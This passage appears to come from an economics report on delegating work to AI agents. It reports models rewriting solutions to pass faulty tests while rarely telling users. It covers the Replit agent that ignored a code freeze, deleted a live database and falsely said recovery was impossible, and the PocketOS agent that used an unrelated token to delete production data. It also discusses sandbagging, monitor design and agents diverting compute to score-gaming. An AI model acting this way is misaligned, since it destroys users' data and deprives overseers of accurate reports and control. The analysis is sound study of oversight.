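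The models may also refuse less often at work than they did in the experiment. When Rivasseau asked GPT-5.2 whether it was in a test, it answered yes in seven of ten runs, though the question may have suggested the answer. The scenario also resembled a published Anthropic experiment, so developers may have trained their models on similar cases.

In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), none of nine models gave way significantly when a client's management asked for a lower accounting estimate, and eight escalated the matter when the client hinted at a job offer. Human auditors in earlier studies had yielded to pressure from clients and superiors, and to career incentives. The models resisted more than people did, the opposite of what Köbis and colleagues found, but the comparison is indirect because the earlier studies applied stronger pressure. Auditing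 standards also bar auditors from treating a client's opinion as evidence, so a model could resist by following a written rule.

A model that rejects cheating when asked about it may still cheat in its work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) asked models about shortcuts in 200 dilemmas, then gave them 120 tasks in which a faulty test contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, but in 103 of the tasks it rewrote its solution to pass the faulty test, and it clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in either part. A firm that wants to know whether an AI agent will act honestly therefore has to test how it does tasks as well as how it answers questions about cheating.

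Some developers' models now refuse dishonest instructions more often, but a firm that wants an obedient model can still buy one elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues found that participants preferred dishonest delegates when they could see each delegate's past die-roll reports before choosing. Participants were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

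## Coding agents that deleted company data, and the limits firms then set

Firms have lost data because AI agents took steps that nobody had asked for. Two cases are unusually well documented because the owners published long accounts. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing it in plain English, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. In April 2026 an agent running in Cursor, a coding tool, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms.

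### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which the user tells an AI agent what to build and leaves the programming to it. According to SaaStr, he had spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app for the community. The app's database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

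Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing the code. Then some of its database queries returned no results, and it ran commands that deleted the data.

Lemkin had also assumed that the agent's work could not affect live data. Commercial software normally uses separate databases for testing and for customers, but heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for never having considered this.

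When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to SFist (2025). It also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not get the data back. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes.

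SaaStr says that the agent "lied", but puts the word in quotation marks and adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent may have just given a confident wrong answer. That lack of access would not explain Lemkin's other complaint, reported by SFist, that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up what had happened.

The lasting damage was mostly lost time. heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives the same figure for all the time he had spent on the app, so he may have lost less. Replit promised to compensate him.

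Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes:

- Each app would get separate development and production databases, and the agent would work only on the development one by default.
- Users could restore an earlier version of the whole project, including its data, with one click.
- The agent would have access to Replit's documentation, so that it could give correct advice about recovery.
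- A planning mode would let users discuss the project with the agent without any risk of changes.

The first of these is still in place. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent's sessions connect to the development database and that later development work doesn't directly change live data.

Replit's changes reduced the damage an agent could do when it ignored instructions, but none made it more likely to follow them. SaaStr noted that the planning mode still did not enforce a code freeze, which it considered an unsolved problem on every vibe coding platform.

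### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS's customers use its software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent destroyed the company's production data, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by its founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Crane stresses that PocketOS had paid for the best model on offer rather than a cheap one.

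The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found that some login details did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, or digital key, from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The volume contained the live database. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

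The backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Its documentation mentioned this, though Crane says the warning was buried. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

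Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reported that the data "was eventually recovered". ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with helping to restore it within an hour of joining Crane's public thread, but the article gets the date of the deletion wrong, so its timings may be unreliable.

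It is less clear than Crane suggests whether the agent broke a rule. When asked to explain itself, the agent quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. Any sensible developer would have understood that the rule also prohibited something far worse than its examples, and the agent said so in its reply. This is another instance of the problem of incomplete contracts, because whoever wrote the rule had not foreseen this way of destroying data.

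The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as proof that the agent ignored its rules. The Verge advised treating such details with caution because some came from the chatbot itself. When asked why it did something, a language model writes a plausible explanation, which may not match what caused the action. The reply is therefore weak evidence of why the agent ran the command, though the command itself is good evidence of what the agent did.

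Crane asked vendors to require an approval for deletions that an agent cannot supply, to limit each token to particular operations, and to store backups away from the original data. He also asked hosting companies to publish how quickly they can recover lost data. Finally, he wanted vendors to enforce safety rules in the systems an agent connects to, because a rule in the system prompt is only advice.

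### Disobedience, access and backups

The four properties of controllability failed to different degrees in the two cases.

| Property | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Takes instructions | No. The agent ignored an explicit freeze | Unclear. It broke the spirit of a narrowly worded rule |
| Predictable | No. Days of building gave no warning of the deletion | No. A routine test task led to a deletion in the live system |
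| Inspectable | Poorly. The agent gave false information about recovery | Partly. The command was visible afterwards, but the reason was not |
| Can be stopped or corrected | Not stopped, but rollback restored the data | Not stopped in nine seconds, and correction depended on Railway |

Disobedience alone would have done little harm in either case. If Replit had kept separate databases, the agent would have deleted only test data during the freeze, which would have been easy to restore. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web addresses, Railway would have rejected the deletion. Working backups kept the damage small at Replit once Lemkin learned that he could use them. PocketOS had no recent, separate backup, so the mistake became an emergency that affected dozens of other people's bookings. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane put more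 weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's decision.

A hypothetical example shows why a firm might restrict access and keep backups before looking for a more obedient agent. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each month of deleting a live database, and rebuilding the data would cost $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a month. A more obedient agent that made half as many of these mistakes would save $500 a month, while a separate daily backup that cut the cost of each deletion to $5,000 would save $950. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database would save the full $1,000, provided that it never needs that permission for its work.

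The surrounding systems were only part of the cause. The token had sat harmlessly in a file until the agent found it. An ordinary payment script would never have found it, because a script uses only the keys its programmer gives it. An AI agent plans its own steps, so it may use any permission within its reach. A firm that switches from scripts to agents therefore has to remove excess access that it could previously ignore, and this work is part of the cost of oversight.

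The experiments by Köbis and colleagues support Crane's view of system prompts, since written prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but did not eliminate it. Limits built into software are stronger, though they can also fail. In a December 2025 case cited by Crane, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to prevent this.

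### The same mistake by an employee

Poor access controls and poor backups are dangerous whether a person or an agent does the work. A tired developer with the same token as the agent at PocketOS could also have deleted the volume, believing that it held only test data. Railway would not have asked her for confirmation either, and the backups would have been deleted too.

A human employee would probably have been less likely to get that far. Most employees would ask before using a key from an unrelated file, because it feels like borrowing a colleague's pass. They also know they could lose their jobs for deleting customers' data. Firms get this caution from human employees with little effort, but with an AI agent they need permissions and approvals to take its place. The contrast is sharper at Replit, where an employee who kept changing code after eleven written warnings would be either defiant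 or badly confused, and few managers would then let her work on the live database unsupervised.

Kolt's distinction between poor motivation and poor competence fits the PocketOS case fairly well. The deletion did not benefit the agent, which seems to have been trying to finish its task. Better information about the volume's contents might have prevented the mistake.

When a firm retrains a developer who made a mistake, other firms get no protection. But when Replit separated its databases after an agent deleted one customer's data, the change protected all its customers. However, thousands of firms may rely on the same model and hosting company, so a flaw in either can hurt many of them before anyone fixes it.

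This evidence doesn't show whether agents or employees destroy data more often. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. To compare agents with employees, a firm would also need to know how many tasks the agents completed and how often people doing similar tasks cause similar damage. Cyera sells a product for controlling agents, so it has no commercial reason to look for the figure on people.

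### Caution before the failures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many large firms had already tightly limited their own agents before that incident and the one at PocketOS three months earlier.

The best evidence is a survey of 505 decision makers at large companies, conducted by the analyst firm HFS Research in partnership with the IT services company Infosys. *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026) reported the results before the PocketOS deletion. HFS asked what each firm's most advanced AI agent could do.

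| Ability of the firm's most advanced AI agent | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Carries out one task, such as generating a report | 29% |
| Handles several steps, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval | 31% |
| Chooses actions based on context | 20% |
| Sets goals and changes plans when circumstances change | 13% |
| Coordinates with people or other agents on its own | 7% |

Daher and colleagues add the first two rows together and conclude that 60% of firms use agents only for simple, rules-based tasks. This understates what the agents in the second row do. An agent that processes an invoice and sends it to the right person for approval does much of a clerk's job, and leaves the riskiest step, the payment, to someone else.

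Firms also limited how widely their agents worked. The most advanced agent handled a single task or process at 30% of firms and a single department at another 24%. Only 16% had one that worked across the whole company. Most firms also limited agents' access to sensitive data. Clear rules allowed access for particular uses at 53% of firms, while 26% allowed only limited access with strict oversight and 8% actively restricted it. Another 12% were comfortable trusting agents with such data.

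On security, 16% of firms said that their existing systems could readily handle threats specific to AI agents, and 32% thought that they could extend their existing frameworks. Another 29% had some measures that they could adapt, and 23% said that they needed significant upgrades. Daher and colleagues write that more than half of the firms acknowledged needing a major redesign, which overstates these answers.

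Infosys, which sponsored the survey, has a reason to prefer the more pessimistic reading of the results. When it announced them, it presented its own AI product, Topaz, as a way to overcome the obstacles the survey had found. In its headline, Infosys reported that only 14% of firms had scaled up their use of agents, leaving out the further 6% that Daher and colleagues place at a more advanced stage. The report also urges firms to redesign their operations around agents, and Infosys sells help with that work.

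Firms may keep their use of agents narrow for reasons other than caution. They most often cited unready data and infrastructure as a barrier to wider use (44%), followed by cybersecurity (39%) and workforce anxiety or low trust in autonomous systems (27%). A firm whose invoices sit in four incompatible databases can't give an agent a wide task, even if it trusts the agent.

The leaders' own reluctance had more to do with control. When Daher and colleagues asked what kept them from delegating more of their own work to an agent, 47% mentioned data privacy and tracking, 40% feared that errors would affect customers, performance or compliance, and 28% wanted to keep final control or oversight. Control was not among the survey's nine reasons for adopting agents. Those reasons included rethinking the business model (47%) and pressure to cut costs and improve efficiency (32%), but none was about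 workers who shirk or refuse instructions. HFS wrote the list of answers, so this may partly reflect what HFS thought worth asking.

In a 2025 poll of more than 800 senior data executives for the software company Dataiku, 52% said they had delayed or blocked an AI agent in the previous year because they could not explain how it worked. IT Brief UK reported the results that October, so some of these decisions must have come before Lemkin lost his database.

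### How many firms report a failure

Surveys published after July 2026 covered agent misbehavior more directly, with widely varying results. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) describes a Harris Poll for Dataiku of 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries. Among UK CIOs, 53% had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA, and Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026) reports one by the software company ServiceNow.

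Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. An agent that opens a folder it didn't need has acted beyond its scope, but it may not have affected any customer. That case would count in EMA's survey and perhaps in ServiceNow's, while the Replit and PocketOS deletions would count in all three. Any single percentage for how many firms have had trouble with AI agents therefore depends mainly on the definition used.

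Sample size is another problem with the UK figure. An earlier Dataiku poll of 600 CIOs included only 75 from the UK, according to Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. If the newer poll had the same proportion, it included about 86 UK respondents, and the 53% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The 53% is therefore too imprecise to show that most UK firms have had such a failure, although the UK figure would still be clearly higher than 31%.

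The UK figure may be high because British firms had been quicker to deploy agents. In the 2025 poll, 43% of UK data leaders had delayed or blocked an agent, compared with 58% in the United States and 59% in France and Germany. UK respondents later reported unusually many failures, which fits the idea that holding agents back prevents trouble. But the two polls had different respondents, and a firm with more agents will have more failures even if each agent is equally safe.

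The UK CIOs' answers about oversight are more worrying than the number of failures. Only 49% could produce an audit trail showing what an AI agent had done, and 68% said they would need more than 24 hours to detect an agent that had gone wrong. Detection within a day would let a firm repair damage and find its cause, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so only limits set in advance could have prevented it.

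Dataiku, like Infosys, benefits from such results. The day after The News International's article, LeMagIT's *Agent Management* (2026) reported that Dataiku was about to release tools for governing AI agents. Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, used the survey to argue that watching an agent differs from deciding whether it should keep running, and that most companies cannot do the second. He may well be right, but his company sells tools for this purpose.

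### Narrower tasks rather than fewer agents

If these failures had made firms want fewer agents, some sign of withdrawal should have appeared by now. The closest is a finding from February, when Dataiku (2026) reported that 85% of CIOs had seen problems with traceability or explainability delay or stop an AI project before it went into use. The figure covers AI projects in general and does not separate a week's delay from abandonment. It also includes CIOs whose firms had fifty successful projects and one delayed one. It shows that firms check some projects before release, but gives almost no information about how many they cancel.

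*Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (Gross, 2026) reports data from the research firm Gartner suggesting that companies struggle partly because they don't know how to measure an AI project's success or when to shut it down. A firm in that position could keep running an agent it isn't satisfied with, so continued use doesn't prove that the agent has been worth its cost.

In Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job*, a poll of 900 chief executives, confidence in deploying AI agents at scale dropped from 41% to 31%. Yet in Deloitte's 2026 survey, 74% of respondents expected their companies to use AI agents at least moderately by 2027. Executives can hold both views if they feel less sure about agents but expect competitors to use them anyway.

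Firms' actions are better evidence than their confidence or plans, and firms have given agents financial work even where they cannot check it. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) reports that more than a third of firms have put AI agents to work in finance and accounting, while most cannot verify what their agents do.

Supervision seems to have grown more slowly than use. Only 19% of the data executives in the 2025 Dataiku poll always required an agent to show its work before they approved it. Deloitte found that about 80% of organizations lacked mature governance for AI agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, live monitoring and audit trails. In the HFS survey, 40% said a lack of training in working with agents was one of their biggest challenges.

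Narrowing an agent's tasks can partly make up for weak supervision, because it lowers the expected loss without more spending on oversight. An agent that can route invoices but not pay them needs little watching, since its worst mistake is to send an invoice to the wrong person. For a firm without skilled supervisors, narrow tasks may be the cheapest safe choice. But they also lower the value of the agent's output, so the firm misses some of the promised gain from AI agents. In the HFS survey, 28% of firms had seen no measurable value so far.

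In the two deletion cases, neither owner's account ends with a call to give up coding agents. Crane was angry mainly at Railway, and he advised its customers to check what their tokens could do and to reconsider connecting agents to live systems through it. SaaStr recommended using vibe coding for prototypes and less important apps, and keeping traditional methods for systems that a business depends on.

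After the deletion, TechSpot quoted Lemkin as saying "I will never trust Replit again", but SFist reported that he kept using it and praised its "mega improvements". He didn't need to trust the agent as much once it could no longer reach his live data.

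## A model of delegating to an AI agent whose aims are hidden

After an AI agent does something like the PocketOS deletion, a firm may want to check its agents more closely, or it may stop using them. A small calculation with invented figures shows when distrust leads to each response.

### What an inspection is worth

As an illustration, suppose an AI agent is aligned with the firm's aims with probability *p*, and then earns the firm 100. Otherwise it has some other aim and loses the firm 400. The firm can't tell which kind it has. An employee could do the work instead, with a net value of 0. Without further information, the agent is worth an average of

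*100p − 400(1 − p)*

so the firm should deploy it only if *p* is above 0.8. A perfect inspection would reveal the agent's aims in advance. The firm would then use only an aligned agent and could expect 100*p*. The most it should pay for the inspection is the smaller of 400(1 − *p*) and 100*p*.

| Chance that the agent is aligned | Choice without an inspection | Value of a perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|
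| 0.99 | AI agent | 4 |
| 0.9 | AI agent | 40 |
| 0.8 | Either | 80 |
| 0.5 | Employee | 50 |
| 0.2 | Employee | 20 |

When trust is above 0.8, the firm would use the agent without an inspection. Inspecting protects the firm from a bad agent, so the inspection becomes more valuable as trust falls. When trust is below 0.8, the firm would reject the agent without an inspection. Inspecting then helps only if it reveals that the agent is good, which becomes less likely as trust falls.

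Suppose the inspection costs 30. The firm buys it if *p* is between 0.3 and 0.925. If the firm trusts the agent more than that, it deploys the agent unchecked, and if it trusts the agent less, it uses the employee. Bad news that lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.85 therefore makes the firm start inspecting, while bad news that lowers it from 0.35 to 0.25 makes the firm stop.

Firms stop delegating at a higher *p* when inspections are poor. If an inspection catches only half of the misaligned agents, it is worth 40 at *p* = 0.8 but only 10 at 0.7. Below two-thirds it is worth nothing, because even an agent that passes is too risky to use.

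### Limiting what the agent can influence

A firm can also keep the agent but give it less information. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this option with a medical example. A hospital gains 1 from treating a patient who needs a risky treatment, loses 1 from treating a patient who doesn't, and gets 0 from leaving a patient untreated. The hospital knows from its records that 40% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It gives an AI one more fact about each patient, whether they have a trait found in 40% of patients, and asks how the trait relates to the need for treatment.

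In the best case, the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the trait still identifies exactly who needs treatment, but the AI reports that nobody with the trait needs it and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the same total as in the hospital's records, so checking the report against them does not expose the lie. The hospital then treats 60% of its patients, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

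The hospital can limit the damage by choosing a rarer trait. If just under 20% of patients have it, the AI can get at most that share of patients treated, so the hospital gains or loses at most about 0.2. The best choice depends on how much weight the hospital gives to the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading this weight as the probability of misalignment. In this example, the hospital should use the more common trait if the weight is below a third, the rarer trait if it is between a third and a half, and no AI if it is above a half.

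This middle option is useful only when the records leave the right decision fairly uncertain. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, or more than two-thirds do, the hospital should switch from full reliance to none once the weight passes a half. In these cases, each patient the AI can influence adds as much to the best case as it takes from the worst, so the middle option has no advantage.

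In the model's worst case, the misaligned AI knows the truth and tries to do as much harm as it can without contradicting the records. The coding agents that bypassed their own libraries were not trying to hurt anyone, and a firm that mostly expects failures like theirs has less reason to withdraw.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports limiting the kinds of decisions a firm delegates, because delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating particular kinds can be rational even when the agent is moderately misaligned, if it is accurate enough or can do things its owner can't. A firm could therefore sensibly let an agent sort its invoices but not negotiate with suppliers.

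### Ability that an agent can hide but not fake

So far the firm has known what the agent can do and been unsure only of its aims. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat both as unknown. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. Here the rules set the agent's rewards or permissions, and the firm can base them on test scores, interviews or the agent's record.

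An agent may deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging. An agent that can draft contracts can appear unable to by handing in a bad one, but an agent that lacks the skill can't pass a test of it. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored worse after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. This can happen even if an agent doesn't understand the situation. If developers retrain the agents they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, they may end up with agents that misbehave only where they don't check.

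Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle from economics, which narrows a firm's search through the many possible combinations of tests and permissions. For any scheme, the firm could work out how each type of agent would behave and then switch to a direct scheme, in which the agent states its aims and abilities and receives the permissions, rewards and instructions it would have ended up with anyway. Lying would get the agent only what it could have had by imitating another type under the original scheme, which it already had no reason to do. The firm can therefore achieve any achievable result with a scheme under which the agent does best by being honest and obedient.

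This means that if no direct scheme can achieve a certain result while making honesty and obedience worthwhile for the agent, no cleverer test can achieve it either. It doesn't mean that agents will be honest. A direct scheme also has to rule out double deviations, in which an agent first pretends to be weak and then disobeys its instructions.

Their sandbagging example applies this to tests that determine an agent's permissions. Suppose a firm sets each agent's payment limit according to its score. If more capable agents are also better aligned, the firm wants to give them higher limits. These agents have no reason to underperform, and weaker agents can't fake a high score, so the firm does as well as if it knew everything about them. If more capable agents are worse aligned, the firm wants to give them lower limits, but they can score badly on purpose and receive the higher limits meant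 for weaker agents. The firm can then do no better than setting the same limit for every agent, which it could do without the test.

The value of testing an agent's ability therefore depends on whether more able agents also tend to be better aligned, which a buyer usually doesn't know. The opening calculation didn't have this problem because it assumed an inspection that reveals the agent's aims directly. A test that relies on the agent's own performance gives weaker evidence of those aims.

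### Better aligned or better understood

Developers can try to bring an agent's aims closer to the firm's (alignment) or to reduce the firm's uncertainty about the agent's bias, which Bergemann and colleagues call interpretability. They compare the two in a second example and conclude that alignment and interpretability are "substitutes in the instrument but complements in value".

Disputed invoices can illustrate the model. The right payment is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right amount but prefers to pay somewhat more, and the firm doesn't know exactly how much more. The firm's loss grows with the square of the error. It can't see the right amount, but it can set a maximum payment. Measured in thousands of dollars, the best maximum is

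*1 − √(m² + s²)*

where *m* is the average overpayment the firm expects and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty around that average. Only the sum of the two squares matters, so lowering either one lets the firm raise the limit in the same way. This is what "substitutes in the instrument" means.

"Complements in value" means that improving either one makes improving the other more worthwhile. A better-aligned agent gets a higher limit, which gives it more freedom it could misuse, so it becomes more important to be sure that it won't.

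The table applies the formulas to invented figures. A $100 error counts as a loss of 100 points, and a $200 error as a loss of 400. In the second column, the agent is equally likely to be biased by $100 more or $100 less than the average. The third column shows the loss from an agent that always has the average bias. In the last column, the agent is again one of the two from the second column, but the firm inspects it and sets the limit to suit its bias.

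| Average overpayment | Two possible agents | One predictable agent | Two possible agents, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 154 | 87 | 147 |
| $200 | 332 | 293 | 313 |
| $300 | 549 | 540 | 520 |
| $400 | 726 | 747 | 687 |

Replacing the uncertain agent with the predictable one saves about 68 points when the average overpayment is $100, but only 9 when it is $300. This is the complementarity that Bergemann and colleagues describe. At $400 the predictable agent is worse. The payment limit already prevents much of the harm from the more biased of the two possible agents, so the firm would rather keep the chance of getting the less biased one.

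By contrast, inspecting an agent becomes more valuable as alignment gets worse. It saves about 8 points when the average overpayment is $100 and about 39 when it is $400. The difference arises because the model's measure of interpretability compares agents with the same average bias but different amounts of uncertainty, while an inspection reveals which agent the firm has and so can also change the average bias. The value of inspection eventually falls too. If both possible agents would overpay by at least $500, the firm does best to pay a flat $500 on every dispute, so finding out which agent it has is worth nothing.

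Asking the agent about its bias wouldn't replace the inspection. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single limit for all agents works at least as well as any menu of permissions based on what agents say about themselves, because a more biased agent would say whatever got it a looser limit.

The complementarity holds only if the firm sets the best possible limit, its uncertainty is symmetrical around the average, and no possible bias exceeds the limit. If the firm sets no limit, the expected loss is *m*² + *s*², and the benefit of reducing either *m* or *s* no longer depends on the other. The agent must also know the right answer, so the example is a poor guide to failures like the PocketOS deletion, where the agent apparently guessed wrong about what it was deleting.

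The model also covers only one round of decisions. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends it to a continuing relationship, in which what the firm observes today affects what it permits tomorrow. The prospect of wider permissions later can then lead an agent to behave better now. Better monitoring gives the firm more options, but it isn't always best for the firm to disclose everything it finds, because disclosure can change how the agent behaves. Tian's results give a reason for granting autonomy in stages, though the permissions need not widen at every stage. These results assume that future permissions affect what an agent does. Vaid's experiments give some reason to doubt this, since many AI agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had already rejected.

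### Norms that people bring to the job

In all these models the firm knows what counts as a good result, but real instructions have gaps, which people fill using shared norms. Hadfield and Koh connect this ability to relational contracts, informal understandings that last without court enforcement because both sides value the future relationship. Much of the cooperation inside firms depends on these contracts. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could give AI agents the ability to fill gaps as people do, and note that developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served.

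Norms also make people easier to inspect. After seeing a clerk handle several awkward invoices sensibly, a manager can guess how she will handle the next one, and even how she will treat a rude supplier. The same guess is riskier with an AI agent. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a language model that researchers had trained to write insecure code also advised users with marital troubles to hire an assassin. A firm that tested only the model's code would not have discovered this.

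### When checking costs more than the work

A firm may also deploy an agent it doesn't trust and not check it at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become common because AI makes doing work cheap faster than it makes checking work cheap. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost for a person to check it is

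*w × t / S*

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time until a mistake comes to light and *S* is the checker's experience. A firm checks a task only if this cost is below its budget for checking. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect this zone to grow from both sides. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, and automation removes the junior work through which people become experienced checkers.

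A firm might knowingly leave an AI agent's work unchecked if checking costs more than the errors would. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employee processes an invoice for $5 and an AI agent does it for 5 cents. Checking the agent's work costs $2 per invoice and catches every error. Without checks, 1% of invoices go wrong and each error costs the firm $100, an average of $1 per invoice. The agent costs $2.05 per invoice with checks and $1.05 without them, so the firm skips the checks.

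If each error also costs a supplier $150, the unchecked agent costs the firm and its suppliers a combined $2.55 per invoice, and checking would be worthwhile. The firm still doesn't check, because most of the benefit would go to its suppliers. Catalini and colleagues argue that the same thing happens across the whole economy, with firms keeping the gains from unchecked agents and passing on part of the risk.

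Some evidence fits their account. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. IDC's finding that many firms use agents in finance without being able to verify their work also fits. But in the HFS survey most firms had confined their agents to narrow tasks, which suggests that many firms delegate less when the work is hard to check.

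### Testing the cost-of-checking argument

The prediction that the gap will widen depends heavily on how Catalini and colleagues set up the model. In its core version, computing power lowers the cost of doing work but has no direct effect on the cost of checking it, so as computing power increases, the share of tasks that agents can do has to grow faster than the share that people can check. They also allow for remedies, including tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to follow and simulated practice for future checkers. Whether such tools improve faster than the agents would have to be measured, because it can't be determined from the model.

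The formula may also exaggerate the cost of slow feedback. If a supplier takes three months to notice a missing payment, the firm carries a risk for three months, but it doesn't pay someone to check that invoice the whole time. Catalini and colleagues include the delay because somebody remains responsible for the result until the outcome is known. That reasoning suits a venture capital investment, one of their examples, much better than it suits an invoice.

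Some work is far easier to check than to do. Catalini and colleagues mention protein-folding predictions and new mathematical proofs, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. Opacity matters less for such work, but the check still has to cover everything the firm wants, which the automated tests in Microsoft's coding experiment did not.

AI can also do the checking. Catalini and colleagues accept that this would bring the price of a check close to zero, but warn that the AI agent and the AI checker may have the same blind spots. In their model, an agent's aims therefore drift away from its owner's much faster when AI does the checking than when people do. They assume this difference rather than estimate it. It would probably be smaller if the two systems came from different developers, or if the checker had separate evidence, such as the supplier's records.

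A checker that shares many of the agent's blind spots can still be better than none. Suppose an agent gets 5% of 1,000 invoices wrong, which makes 50 errors. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves 5, while one with many of the agent's blind spots that catches only 40% leaves 30. The danger is that the firm mistakes the poor checker for the good one. If it then gives the agent 10,000 invoices, 300 errors get through, six times as many as from the original 1,000 with no checker.

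An AI monitor may also have aims of its own. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, the monitor is a weaker AI system that can see how biased a stronger agent is but can't do the agent's work. The firm can let the monitor approve or reject the agent, choose which actions to permit, or set the agent's rewards. Each extra power helps the monitor get the result it prefers, which may not be the one the firm prefers.

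In the disputed invoices example, suppose the monitor favours overpaying by $100 and the agent either has no bias or favours overpaying by $300. By the paper's formulas, the firm should let the monitor only approve or reject the agent if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%. It should let the monitor choose the permitted payments if the chance is between about 9% and 12%, and set the rewards if it is higher. The more the firm distrusts its agent, the more power it should thus give the monitor, even though it doesn't fully trust the monitor either.

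Bergemann and colleagues also prove that a firm can get exactly the right payment without knowing the monitor's bias, as long as it knows how large the bias could be. The firm does this by restricting which rewards the monitor can set. But few finance departments would accept the design, because it relies on letting the agent make absurd payments, which the agent would choose only if the monitor misstated the agent's bias. If the monitor's bias could be as large as $100, the agent would have to be free to pay more than $1,558 on a dispute worth at most $1,000.

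Sampling is a simpler way to make checking cheaper, and it considerably weakens the argument about cost. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At $2 per invoice, this costs $600 whether the agent handled three thousand invoices or three million. The firm can use the same method to estimate how many errors an AI checker misses. Sampling works only if the agent can't tell which invoices the person will check, and only for errors that are fairly common. If one payment in 100,000 is ruinous, a sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including it.

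## A model of an economy in which AI agents divert computing power

When thousands of firms make similar decisions about how closely to check their AI agents, they change wages and the risk that one firm's agents will damage other firms. A single firm can usually ignore its own contribution to these effects. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies both effects with a model of a whole economy. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks. He uses the model to test whether market prices can restrain agents that neglect their work, and whether firms left to themselves buy the right amounts of AI and verification.

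### An agent with two aims

Each firm in the model owns some computing capacity, *A*, and lets an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent puts part of it, *a*, into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task that earns the agent a score but is worth nothing to the owner. A coding agent, for example, might use computing power to pass a performance test without writing the software the firm needs. The owner then hires workers to complement however much useful work the agent does.

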